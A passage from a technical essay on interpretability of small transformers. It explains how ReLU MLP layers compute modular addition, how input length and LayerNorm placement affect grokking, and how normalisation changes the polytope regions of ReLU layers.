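½(cos ωa + cos ωb, sin ωa + sin ωb) = m (cos s, sin s),

where m = cos(ω(a − b)/2) and s = ω(a + b)/2.

The angle s depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the factor m only on their difference. If m is negative, the vector points in the direction opposite to the angle s.

Almost every neuron in the model responds mainly to one frequency. Leaving out biases, neuron i has a pre-activation of about r_i m cos(s + φ_i), where r_i is a positive strength and φ_i is the neuron's phase. The factor m is the same for every neuron of that frequency. Because ReLU is positively homogeneous,

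ReLU(r_i m cos(s + φ_i)) = r_i |m| ReLU(± cos(s + φ_i)),

with the sign of m inside the bracket. So |m| comes out of every neuron unchanged and multiplies the whole group's output. The angle s, together with the sign, determines which neurons are on. With GELU, |m| could not have been taken out of the sum.

### The sum over neurons as an integral

Yip and colleagues found that a neuron with phase φ_i affects the logit for c in proportion to cos(ωc + 2φ_i). The neurons of one frequency therefore contribute

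|m| Σ_i w_i ReLU(± cos(s + φ_i)) cos(ωc + 2φ_i),

where w_i combines the neuron's input and output strengths. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum resembles the way one estimates the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle of width w_i. With more and more neurons, the sum approaches a multiple of

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(ω(a + b − c)),

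taken over a full turn, from −π to π.

The result follows from substituting θ = φ + s, which measures phases from the direction of the input. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − (2s − ωc)), which splits into a cos 2θ term and a sin 2θ term. The sine term integrates to zero because ReLU(cos θ) is even and sin 2θ is odd. The cosine term gives cos(2s − ωc) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3. Since 2s = ω(a + b), the first factor is cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

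Changing the sign of m does not change the integral, even though ReLU's scaling rule covers only positive factors. A negative m activates the neurons on the opposite side of the circle from those that a positive m would activate. The phases of the two sets differ by π, so their doubled phases differ by a full turn and their output weights are the same.

A modest number of neurons is enough for a rough answer. If a = b = c = 0 and twelve neurons have phases 30 degrees apart, only five have a positive pre-activation. Their contributions add up to 1 + 2(0.433) − 2(0.25) = 1.366. Multiplying this by a width of π/6 gives 0.715, compared with the exact value of 0.667. In the trained model, the phases for frequency 12 were on average 0.054 radians apart, which would put about 116 neurons around the circle.

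### Two pairs with the same sum

With p = 59, the pairs (50, 50) and (34, 7) both have the answer 41. At frequency 12, the angle s is about 61 degrees for both. But for (50, 50) the factor m is 1, while for (34, 7), where a − b = 27, it is

cos(12 · 27π/59) ≈ −0.027.

The second pair therefore gives the MLP layer a vector that is nearly 38 times shorter and points the opposite way. The other half of the neurons switches on, and the layer still produces a cosine that peaks at c = 41. But its amplitude is nearly 38 times smaller, so frequency 12 hardly helps with this pair.

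When the factor |m| is near zero at one frequency, the other frequencies compensate. For the same pair, |m| is 0.73 at frequency 18, 0.34 at frequency 21 and 0.98 at frequency 22. A model with several frequencies is unlikely to have all its factors near zero for the same difference. One frequency would not be enough. In Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention model, accuracy fell to 32.8% when only one circle was kept.

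In this model, the length of the MLP layer's input thus encodes how far apart a and b are on the circle. The model has no normalisation step, so this length carries through to the logits and affects how far the right answer's logit is above the others. LayerNorm would rescale the input before it reached the neurons. An analyst who kept only the input's direction would predict the right answer for (34, 7) at frequency 12 but miss how weak the signal was.

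### What biases would change

The formulas above have no biases. Yip and colleagues left the MLP layer's biases out of their main derivation but listed them among the terms a complete error bound would have to include. Trained neurons can have biases. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a poster by Yip, Agrawal and Gross on the same work, gives examples such as ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253).

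The omission matters most when m is small, since biases count for more when the input is small. Suppose all neurons of one frequency have the same bias b, so that the pre-activation is m cos θ + b. Doing the integral again gives the old result multiplied by

(1 − b²/m²)^(3/2)

as long as b is smaller in size than m. Beyond that point the result is zero, because the neurons are either all on, which makes the layer linear, or all off. For b = 0.02, the correction is less than 0.1% when m = 1. At m = 0.027 the signal falls to 29% of its already small value.

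A shared bias weakens the signal without moving its peak. More generally, Yip and colleagues argue in an appendix that the sum stays proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)) when the neurons have a common bias and also respond weakly to a second frequency. Their argument relies on the symmetry of the neurons around the circle. Without a bias, the ReLU's homogeneity makes the strength of the signal exactly proportional to |m|, but adding a bias breaks this proportionality.

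### How well the account fits trained models

The main clue was that, at each neuron's primary frequency, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. This relationship explained more than 99% of the variation in output phase (R² > 0.99). The primary frequency also explained more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' pre-activations and more than 98% in their output weights.

Yip and colleagues then measured how far the weighted sum in the trained model was from the integral. They also proved an upper bound on this error without running the layer on all possible inputs. The neurons' rectangles approximate the area under a curve whose slope is never steeper than 2, so at any point a rectangle's height is wrong by at most twice that point's distance from the phase at which the neuron samples the curve. Adding up these bounds, and allowing for output phases that are not exactly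 doubled, gives a single bound that holds for every a, b and c.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error, relative to the integral | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound on the error | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

Replacing the integral with zero would give an error of 100%, so bounds of 48% to 70% are informative about the layer, but only weakly. They are loose because the proof assumes that all errors have the same sign, whereas errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel. The proof also leaves out the biases, the parts of the stream that come from other sources, and the linear half of ReLU, which turns out to matter.

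To check whether the first model was typical, Yip and colleagues trained 151 models with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, excluding neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons out of 512. In 78 of the 100, the doubled phase held with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. The measured errors were all below 10% in 82% of the 358 combinations of model and frequency. The account therefore describes most of these models well, but a sizeable minority depart from it in some respect.

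### Why the logits look like a clock's

The clock formula fit the model's full logits better than the pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86. If the layer computed pizza logits, the pizza formula should have fit best.

The explanation lies in a weaker component of each neuron. Neurons with a primary frequency of 12 also respond a little to frequency 24, and in general the second-largest frequency is almost always double the first. Its phase is also doubled, with an extra half turn. At the doubled frequency the average of the two embeddings has the factor cos(ω(a − b)), so each pre-activation gains a small term proportional to

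−cos(ω(a − b)) cos(2s + 2φ_i).

ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the two halves treat the primary and secondary terms differently. For the primary frequency, the linear half x/2 adds up to zero over the circle of phases, and |x|/2 does all the work of doubling the angle. The secondary term already has a doubled angle. The linear half passes it through to the logits, where it adds a multiple of

−cos(ω(a − b)) cos(ω(a + b − c)).

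Since cos(ω(a − b)) = 2m² − 1, this contribution strengthens the correct answer when m is near zero and weakens it when m is near 1 or −1. If it had, for illustration, a quarter of the primary term's strength, the combined signal would be |m| + 0.25(1 − 2m²), which is 0.75 for (50, 50) and about 0.28 for (34, 7). The ratio between the two pairs' signals would drop from nearly 38 to less than 3, so the logits would depend much less on a − b and look more like a clock's.

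Yip and colleagues confirmed this by looking at the contribution of the absolute-value half alone, which the pizza formula fitted with an R² of 0.99 and the clock formula with an R² of 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues had already seen the doubled frequencies in the embeddings and called them accompanying pizzas. They recognised that these work best exactly where the main circles fail, but thought them unimportant in the finished model because the three main circles alone reached 99.7% accuracy. The two results are compatible because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, and a small secondary term can change the size of the logits considerably without changing which is largest.

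### What later work confirms and disputes

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found doubled phases and a nearly uniform spread of phases in a simpler two-layer network with no biases and p = 23. They also tested which half of ReLU the correct answers depend on by swapping the activation function after training. With |x|, x² or x⁴ in place of ReLU, the network still got every answer right. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers.

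These swaps also show what homogeneity does and does not do. Accuracy stayed at 100% with an exponential and with a smooth relative of ReLU, neither of which is homogeneous, so the trained weights can solve the task without it. Homogeneity is what lets an analyst write down how the signal depends on m. Squaring a pre-activation, for instance, replaces |m| with m², and

m² cos(ω(a + b − c)) = ½ cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2b − c)).

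When He and colleagues summed over all frequencies, they found two false peaks, at c = 2a and c = 2b, each half as high as the true one. These peaks result from the dependence on a − b, and the model must outweigh them to give the right answer.

The distinction between clocks and pizzas has held up less well. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, including a clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that networks with ordinary attention form the same disc in their pre-activations as those with constant attention. In both, the neurons respond most strongly when a is close to b. The researchers conclude that both architectures implement the same algorithm. This fits Yip and colleagues' finding that a network with pizza-like neurons produced clock-like logits. The form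 of the logits is therefore weak evidence about what happens in the MLP layer.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find one architecture that behaves differently. If the network receives the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of added together, each neuron can have separate phases φ_a and φ_b for the two inputs. Its pre-activation is then

cos(ωa + φ_a) + cos(ωb + φ_b) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2 + (φ_a − φ_b)/2) cos(s + (φ_a + φ_b)/2).

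Each neuron still has a factor that depends on a − b, and ReLU still passes the size of that factor through, but the factor now differs between neurons. A difference that makes one neuron inactive leaves others fully active. In the trained networks, total activation was roughly equal for all input pairs. The route from a − b to the logits therefore depends on adding the two embeddings before the nonlinearity, which gives all the neurons of a frequency the same factor.

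The weights do not always follow a cosine. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with separate input weights for a and b and found weights close to square waves, jumping between a high and a low value. The output phase was the sum of the two input phases, which reduces to the doubling rule when the two are equal. Biases were about 2% of the size of the weights. In 256-neuron ReLU networks that Swaroop built by hand, square-wave inputs gave 98.5% accuracy, against 97.9% for cosines. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* assumes smooth waves, so its integral would need reworking for a network with square-wave weights. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) also constructs a network explicitly, a two-layer ReLU network whose input weights resemble those of the pizza algorithm.

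The account also assumes that each neuron has one main frequency. According to He and colleagues, this happens because frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned grows fastest. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the frequencies and the phase rule from the statistics of the training data, without assuming that sines and cosines matter. Their derivation needs small initial weights and an activation function that is smooth near zero, so it does not apply directly to ReLU.

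Training does not always align a ReLU neuron with a single Fourier frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) studied a network with one ReLU neuron and proved that, for a range of starting weights with positive probability, training ends with the neuron off for every input. Its weights then stop changing, with their variation spread over all frequencies. In the basic example the variation is spread exactly equally, so for p = 59 each of the 29 frequencies would account for about 3.4% of it. An appendix, drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol and edited by Memana, adds a second case in which the neuron stays on but fits only one pair of inputs.

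Both cases rely on ReLU being exactly flat below zero, and a single neuron could not learn the whole task. The result therefore rules out a theorem about every neuron, but it does not rule out the pattern that researchers find in wide networks. Swaroop's networks also contained some neurons without a clear frequency, and silencing them changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

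## What happens when LayerNorm is added to the modular-addition transformer

Nanda and colleagues left LayerNorm out of their modular-addition transformer, as did several later studies. Leaving it out makes the model easier to analyse, but it also lets the length of the residual stream carry information, as the factor |m| does. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) put LayerNorm at different places in the model and found that its position strongly affects grokking, the long delay between memorising and generalising.

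### Six versions of one model

Singh and colleagues kept the original one-layer set-up for addition modulo 113, in which the MLP layer has no biases. They also kept the strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. They trained each model for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 40,000 for Nanda and colleagues. They counted a model as generalising once its loss on the held-out pairs fell below 0.01.

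| Inputs that LayerNorm rescales | Result |
|---|---|
| MLP layer | Generalised first |
| MLP layer, queries, keys and values | Second of the four main versions |
| Queries, keys and values | Third, only slightly ahead of the model without LayerNorm |
| None | Last of the four main versions |
| Values only | Much faster than without LayerNorm, but slower than with LayerNorm on the MLP input alone |
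| Queries and keys only | Did not generalise within 10,000 epochs |

In the attention layer, LayerNorm on the values speeds up generalisation and LayerNorm on the queries and keys slows it, which helps to explain why applying it to all three changes little. These opposing effects would also explain why the model with LayerNorm everywhere was slower than the one with LayerNorm on the MLP input alone.

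The four main versions all learned periodic embeddings. To measure this, Singh and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embedding table and divided the variance between frequencies by the variance within them. The ratio is high when a few frequencies dominate. The models passed a ratio of 1 in the same order as they generalised, so LayerNorm seems to change how soon the model learns a Fourier solution rather than whether it learns one.

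### The scale-removal test

LayerNorm helps most at the MLP input, and Singh and colleagues suspected this was because the MLP layer was using the size of its input as a shortcut for memorising the training pairs. To check, they trained a model without LayerNorm and, at every training step, computed a second training loss with the MLP input y replaced by y/‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of y. They did not train on this second loss.

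The second loss was far above the ordinary training loss. It rose while the model was memorising and fell when the model began to generalise. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on activation scale while memorising and less as it generalises.

The test supports this less firmly than it first appears to. Because the MLP layer has no biases and ReLU is positively homogeneous,

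MLP(y/‖y‖) = MLP(y)/‖y‖.

Dividing the input by its length therefore doesn't switch any neuron on or off. It only makes the layer's output smaller (or larger, if y has length below 1) relative to the skip path, which carries y around the layer.

Dividing each MLP input by its length can by itself greatly raise the loss. Suppose every MLP input has length 10 and the correct logit is 20 above each of the 112 others, which gives a loss of about 0.0000002. If we ignore the skip path, which Nanda and colleagues found their trained models barely used, the division reduces the lead to 2. The loss rises to about 2.8, yet the model still ranks every correct answer first. Every input in this example has the same length, so the model cannot have used length to store information about individual pairs.

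The later fall in the loss is open to a similar doubt, because weight decay may have shortened the MLP inputs by then, and dividing shorter inputs by their length would do less damage. Singh and colleagues do not report a better control, which would rescale every input to the average length. This would remove the differences in length between inputs but keep their typical size.

The logits in this network are W_U(y + MLP(y)), so multiplying y by c multiplies every logit by c. The length of y can therefore change the model's confidence but not which answer it ranks first. If scale is a shortcut here, it probably works by lowering the training loss on answers the model already gets right. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) describes such a process, in which a network enlarges its residual stream to reduce its loss without learning the general rule.

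The training runs are stronger evidence than the test because LayerNorm changed what the model could learn during them. But they don't isolate the shortcut's effect either. With LayerNorm on the MLP input, weight decay can shrink the embedding and attention weights with little effect on what the MLP layer receives. Each update is then larger relative to those weights and changes their direction more, which may itself speed up learning.

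### Queries, keys and values

The size of the input to the queries and keys controls how sharply a head attends. Singh and colleagues measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on one token. Normalising the inputs to the queries and keys lowered the entropy. Lower entropy hurts performance on modular addition because the model needs information from both a and b.

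In a 128-dimensional stream, LayerNorm with a gain of 1 scales a mean-zero vector of length 1 to length √128, or about 11.3. If this happens to both the query and key inputs, every score becomes 128 times larger. Scores of (0.02, 0, 0), which give almost equal attention to three tokens, become (2.56, 0, 0), and the first token receives about 87% of the attention.

Without LayerNorm, the model can soften attention by shrinking its embeddings. LayerNorm removes that option, though the model can still soften attention by shrinking the query and key matrices or LayerNorm's gain. It can no longer use the length of a token's embedding vector to set how sharply that token attends.

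*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for this explanation. Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention block on addition modulo 117 and periodically rescaled its weights to keep their norms roughly constant. The model generalised quickly and consistently without LayerNorm but failed completely with it. They attribute the failure to enlarged attention inputs, which made attention too sharp, while the fixed weight norms kept the model from compensating. The model generalised again when they applied weight decay to LayerNorm's gains.

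Yildirim forced each head to give a third of its attention to each of the three tokens. With this constraint, a model with LayerNorm reached 100% test accuracy in all ten runs, and Yildirim reports that the usual delay disappeared. So a model that can't attend too sharply seems to learn the task easily, even with normalised inputs.

The values behave like the MLP path because they do not affect the attention weights. For a given attention pattern, a head's output is linear in its value inputs, so longer value inputs produce a longer output, which is added to the residual stream that feeds the MLP layer. The model gives its answer at the equals sign, whose embedding is the same for every pair, so all the variation in the MLP input there must come from the attention output.

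Normalising the value inputs removes differences in length between the tokens' embeddings, but not the factor m, which depends on the angle between the two embeddings. LayerNorm on the MLP input comes after the averaging and fixes the length of the averaged vector. This would explain why normalising the values helped, but less than normalising the MLP input.

### How far the ranking holds

Singh and colleagues averaged the four main curves over five random seeds. They found very similar results with RMSNorm, so the effect does not depend on subtracting the mean. A three-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream also behaved much like the one-layer model.

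These results, however, come from one task and one optimiser, and the versions with LayerNorm all used the same learning rate and weight decay. Singh and colleagues showed that raising either setting makes the model without LayerNorm generalise faster. In Yildirim's experiments, raising the learning rate sixfold cut the average delay of a model with LayerNorm from 54,160 epochs to 7,800. Tuning each version separately might therefore narrow the gaps between them or change their order.

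The query-and-key version had not generalised after 10,000 epochs, but it may only have been slow. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer attention model without LayerNorm. Once it had memorised its data, they held the total size of its weights at a chosen multiple of the size at which it normally generalised. At 0.85 times that size, the model took a median of 718 steps to generalise. At 1.15 times, it seemed stuck after 30,000 steps but generalised after about 74,000.

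### Other controlled comparisons

Truong and colleagues mainly study the size of the weights rather than of the activations. Without normalisation, larger weights generally produce larger activations and logits. When they added LayerNorm, the total size of the weights no longer had a consistent value when the model generalised. Only the unembedding matrix still had a consistent size at that point. It comes after the final LayerNorm, so its size still sets the scale of the logits. With LayerNorm, holding any one group of weights at a fixed size changed the delay by no more than about a factor of two.

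This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that scale affects the delay, but the explanation is different. Truong and colleagues argue that large weights slow generalisation wherever they make the network's outputs large, which does not require the MLP layer to have a special role in memorisation. Neither group ran an experiment that would distinguish the two explanations, such as fixing the MLP input at different lengths while keeping the scale of the logits constant.

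*Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (Tiwari et al., 2026) compared two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, with five seeds. Without LayerNorm, the model did not generalise within 100,000 epochs. With LayerNorm but no learned gain or bias, it generalised after about 8,000. However, the weight decay was a thousandth of that used by Singh and colleagues, and grokking is often slow or absent when weight decay is so weak. The paper also lists the same result, 8,000 ± 450 epochs, for an MLP network, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

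Tiwari and colleagues also tried a penalty that pushed the output of each attention and MLP layer towards a standard length. With this penalty and no LayerNorm, the transformer generalised after about 14,500 epochs. Controlling activation size can therefore help even without LayerNorm. They caution, however, that the penalty also changed several other properties of the model.

Yildirim applied a stricter constraint than LayerNorm, fixing the residual stream to length 1 before and after every layer and capping the size of the logits. At the lower learning rate and without weight decay, this model generalised after 2,480 epochs on average, compared with 54,160 for LayerNorm and 51,240 for RMSNorm. Yildirim did not train a model without normalisation, so the experiment does not measure the effect of adding LayerNorm.

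The benefit did not extend to combining permutations of five objects, a task in which the order of the two inputs matters. Yildirim's length-1 models memorised the training data but never generalised within 100,000 epochs, while models with ordinary LayerNorm generalised in eight runs out of ten. Removing length thus suits modular addition, whose solution consists of angles, but can hinder generalisation on other tasks.

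Results from larger models do not suggest that LayerNorm generally prevents memorisation. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) reports that a vision transformer fitted corrupted labels better with LayerNorm than without it. Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, tested 13 models on six vision and language datasets and found that the effect depends on where LayerNorm is placed. It mainly kept learning stable in pre-LN models but affected memorisation in post-LN models.

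### Studying small models without LayerNorm

Small models can be easier to study without LayerNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) notes that LayerNorm makes it harder to represent a network as a sparse graph of components. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) omits it because one of its experiments compares models with matched weight norms, and matching them would mean little if LayerNorm cancelled differences in scale.

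All four main versions have periodic embeddings, which suggests that a model without LayerNorm is a reasonable place to look for the features that solve modular addition. The embeddings are weaker evidence about the MLP layer, because a model with LayerNorm could have the same circular embeddings and still combine them differently.

Findings about the delay transfer less easily, because the length of the memorising stage depends on whether and where the model has LayerNorm, as well as on the learning rate and weight decay. Even recent studies of the same task differ in their use of LayerNorm. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses a single LayerNorm just before the unembedding, which normalises the input to the unembedding but not the input to the MLP. A delay measured in one of these models is a poor guide to the delay in another, let alone in a language model with LayerNorm before every layer.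 To test whether a finding depends on activation scale, researchers can train a second copy of the model with LayerNorm on the MLP input alone, which takes little compute for a model this small.

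## How LayerNorm changes what an MLP layer computes

In the modular-addition models without LayerNorm, the length of the MLP layer's input carried information about how far apart the two numbers were. Researchers who study language models have debated more generally whether a direction in the residual stream keeps its meaning when the vector gets longer. The answer depends on normalisation, biases and what else is in the stream.

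### The polytope account

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that directions alone cannot describe a network with ReLU activations. Each neuron divides the layer's input space with a flat boundary and is active only on one side of it. The neuron's weights set the boundary's orientation, and its bias sets how far the boundary lies from the origin. The boundaries of all the neurons cut the space into convex regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, the same neurons are always active, so the layer acts as a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant).

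Making a vector longer can move it across a boundary into a region with a different affine map. The layer's output may then point in a new direction, which later layers may treat as a different feature. Black and colleagues demonstrated this in InceptionV1, an image classifier. When they scaled up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

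Their other evidence was mixed. As they predicted, boundaries were slightly denser between activations from different classes of image than between activations from the same class. They also expected the network's classification to change where boundaries were dense. But most boundaries lay between an activation and the origin, and lengthening the activation often changed the classification where there were few boundaries. In GPT-2 small, many directions they found with a standard factorisation method had a consistent meaning across polytopes. These polytopes certainly exist in any ReLU network, but it is less clear how often an analyst needs them.

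### One direction, one affine map

InceptionV1 has no LayerNorm, but GPT-2 applies it before every MLP layer. In 2023, this led to the reply that each direction in GPT-2's MLP layers has a single meaning after all, in the narrow sense that the layer applies the same affine map to all vectors in that direction.

For example, a layer might have a two-entry input and two ReLU neurons with pre-activations x₁ − 1 and x₂ − 0.5. The example uses RMSNorm because LayerNorm can produce only two different nonzero outputs from a two-entry vector. The three inputs below point in the same direction.

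| Input | Pre-activations without normalisation | Neurons on | Pre-activations after RMSNorm | Neurons on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1) | (−0.3, −0.4) | Neither | (0.4, −0.3) | First |
| (1.4, 0.2) | (0.4, −0.3) | First | (0.4, −0.3) | First |
| (7, 1) | (6, 0.5) | Both | (0.4, −0.3) | First |

This one direction passes through three regions when there is no normalisation. Normalisation maps all three vectors to (1.4, 0.2) before they reach the neurons, so each neuron gives the same output for all three, whether the activation function is GELU or any other.

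Normalisation does not remove the regions, but it changes their shape. If s is the normalisation scale, a neuron with weights w and bias b is on when w·x/s + b > 0. Multiplying by s, which is positive, gives

w·x + bs > 0.

When x gets longer, s grows in proportion, so the threshold moves out with the vector. For RMSNorm, s is the length of x divided by √d, and the condition becomes

cos θ > −b / (√d ‖w‖),

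where θ is the angle between x and w. The first neuron in the example is on for every vector within 45 degrees of the first axis, and the second for every vector within about 69 degrees of the second axis. Seen from the unnormalised stream, the regions are cones that start at the origin.

The polytope account therefore still applies to transformers in a modified form. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for models with RMSNorm and points out that rescaling a vector does not change which region the preceding computations put it in.

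However, the reply covers only one MLP layer at a time. Suppose the first neuron adds (0, 1) to the stream whenever its activation is 0.4. It adds the same vector to all three inputs, giving (0.7, 1.1), (1.4, 1.2) and (7, 2). The inputs all started 8 degrees from the first axis, but the results are about 58, 41 and 16 degrees from it. Adding the same output turns a short vector further than a long one, so the next layer's input does depend on the original length.

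*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports experimental evidence that a vector's length matters in models with LayerNorm. Its working hypothesis is that direction mainly governs where attention goes and that length affects how strongly later layers process the vector.

### One feature among many

A more serious limitation is that the stream rarely contains a single feature. The reply concerns the direction of the whole vector, but interpretability researchers usually want to know the effect of adding one feature to many others. Strengthening one feature turns the vector towards it and may move it into another region.

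In the same example, let the rest of the stream be (0, 7) and let a feature add an amount a to the first entry. At a = 1 only the second neuron is on, at a = 10 both are on, and at a = 49 only the first is on. The second neuron has no weight on the first entry, so the feature switches it off purely by increasing the normalisation scale. The layer applies a different affine map at each of these three values of a, even though the feature's direction stays the same.

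The other features might still be harmless if their effects on the regions largely averaged out. One way to test this is to rotate a normalised vector gradually towards another direction and see whether the output changes smoothly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did something similar with Qwen2 and OLMo language models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They replaced the stream vector after the first layer with a mixture of the vectors from two prompts, shifted the mixture gradually from one to the other, and measured how much the stream changed after the last layer. Normalisation keeps such vectors close to a sphere, so moving between them mostly changes the direction.

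For unrelated prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a roughly constant rate. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after longer training, and were absent in models with random weights.

Janiak and colleagues also counted how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, which act like ReLU's on/off switch in its MLP, changed sign between the two ends of the path. Hundreds or thousands changed, although the output made only one large jump. A single polytope boundary therefore seems to matter little, and small changes to a feature are fairly safe to treat as linear. Larger changes are not, because the model can jump to a different output. The comparison with polytopes is indirect, though, because the output reflects every remaining layer, while the gate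 count covers only one.

### Layers without biases

A ReLU layer can have cone-shaped regions without any normalisation. If its neurons have no biases, neuron i is on when w_i·x > 0, and multiplying x by a positive number does not change the sign of w_i·x. Each region therefore contains the whole ray from the origin through any of its points, and every boundary passes through the origin. Sharkey, a lead author of the polytope paper, acknowledged in a discussion of it that without biases, polytopes are essentially directions.

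The layer is linear within each cone. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The output is W_out D W_in x, plus the output bias if there is one, and D depends only on the direction of x. In the example, the two neurons without their biases have pre-activations x₁ and x₂, so both are on at (0.7, 0.1) and at (7, 1).

A ReLU layer without biases can still have many linear regions, so the direction of its input alone can select among many linear maps. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted the combinations of active neurons in the two bias-free ReLU layers of a small transformer. Over 220,738 samples, the first layer had 67,313 different combinations and the second had 145,834.

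Normalising the input of such a layer does not change which neurons are on. As *HyperMLP* (2026) notes for a related design, multiplying all pre-activations by the same positive number preserves their signs and so leaves the partition unchanged, but the map may no longer be piecewise linear because the number varies with the input. Normalisation does change the size of the activations, which no longer grow with the length of the input vector.

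In an unnormalised ReLU layer, therefore, an input vector's length can affect which linear region it falls in only if the layer has biases. With LayerNorm, rescaling the whole vector doesn't change the region, even when the layer has biases. Some models are trained without LayerNorm in the hope of making them easier to interpret. In these models, lengthening a residual stream vector can switch neurons on or off unless the MLP layers also lack biases.

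### Computing with LayerNorm

Besides preparing the input for an MLP layer, LayerNorm can act as an activation function. Dividing a vector by its length keeps its direction but is nonlinear in the vector's entries, and a network can use this nonlinearity.

Take a number t, form the vector (t, 1) and rescale it to length 1. The first entry becomes

t / √(t² + 1),

an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Stretching the first entry before normalising makes the curve steeper. With (5t, 1), for instance, t = 0.5 gives 0.93 and t = 1 gives 0.98, while t = −0.5 gives −0.93. The operation turns a graded quantity, such as a temperature, into something close to a choice between hot and cold.

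Shifting the vector before normalising can instead fold the data, so that opposite extremes end up together. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, used this to separate the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0), which no straight line can do:

1. Rotate the points by 45 degrees and keep only the horizontal coordinate. The first pair both land on 0, and the second pair on −0.707 and 0.707.
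2. Add a second coordinate of 0.5 to each, giving (0, 0.5) and (±0.707, 0.5).
3. Rescale each vector to length 1, giving (0, 1) and (±0.816, 0.577).
4. Read off the second coordinate, which is 1 for the first pair and 0.577 for the second.

These steps use plain rescaling in two dimensions. LayerNorm can do the same with three neurons, since centring removes one dimension. Ni and colleagues proved that a network of linear layers and LayerNorms, with three neurons per layer, can assign any labels to any set of distinct samples if it is deep enough. The number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of samples.

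Trained networks can use this nonlinearity too. With LayerNorm as its only nonlinearity, a network can learn to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image dataset. Ni and colleagues tested capacity further by assigning random labels to images, which leaves no rule to learn. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a linear classifier fitted 18.5% of the labels, while linear layers with LayerNorm fitted 55.9%. On MNIST the gain was small, from 15.4% to 19.4%. Batch normalisation did not beat the linear classifier on either dataset, as expected, since it is linear once training is over.

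They also removed every ReLU from a ResNet, an image classifier, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. Test accuracy was 39.3% with batch normalisation and 62.9% with LayerNorm. It rose to 86.7% when they split the channels at each position into 16 groups and normalised each group separately.

Grouping helps because each LayerNorm divides by only one number, however many entries it has. In *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2025) proved that a network with a single LayerNorm between two linear layers cannot approximate every continuous function, no matter how wide it is. When such a network approximates cos(πx), its largest error is at least 1, so it does no better than a network that always outputs 0. Networks with many small LayerNorms side by side do not have this limit. A standard transformer has one full-width LayerNorm before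 each MLP layer, so most of the layer's nonlinear capacity probably still comes from its activation function.

A network can also make normalisation almost linear. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, added a large constant entry M to the vector before RMSNorm. Apart from a fixed factor, normalisation then multiplies the remaining entries, h, by

1 / √(1 + ‖h‖²/M²),

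which is close to 1 when M is much larger than h. With M = 100, a signal of length 10 comes out 9.95 times as long as a signal of length 1. Normalisation still fixes the length of the whole vector, but the length of h survives in the vector's direction. The price is that the signal becomes small, so the gain or the next weights have to enlarge it again.

Ni and colleagues proved that, in an MLP with one hidden layer and a ReLU activation, one extra neuron is enough to cancel the effect of an added RMSNorm to any desired accuracy. LayerNorm needs two, because the added entries must average zero. Trained models may contain something similar, since some GPT-2 models have a direction in the residual stream with a very large activation, and researchers have suggested that it may preserve information about scale.

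### SoLU and the extra LayerNorm

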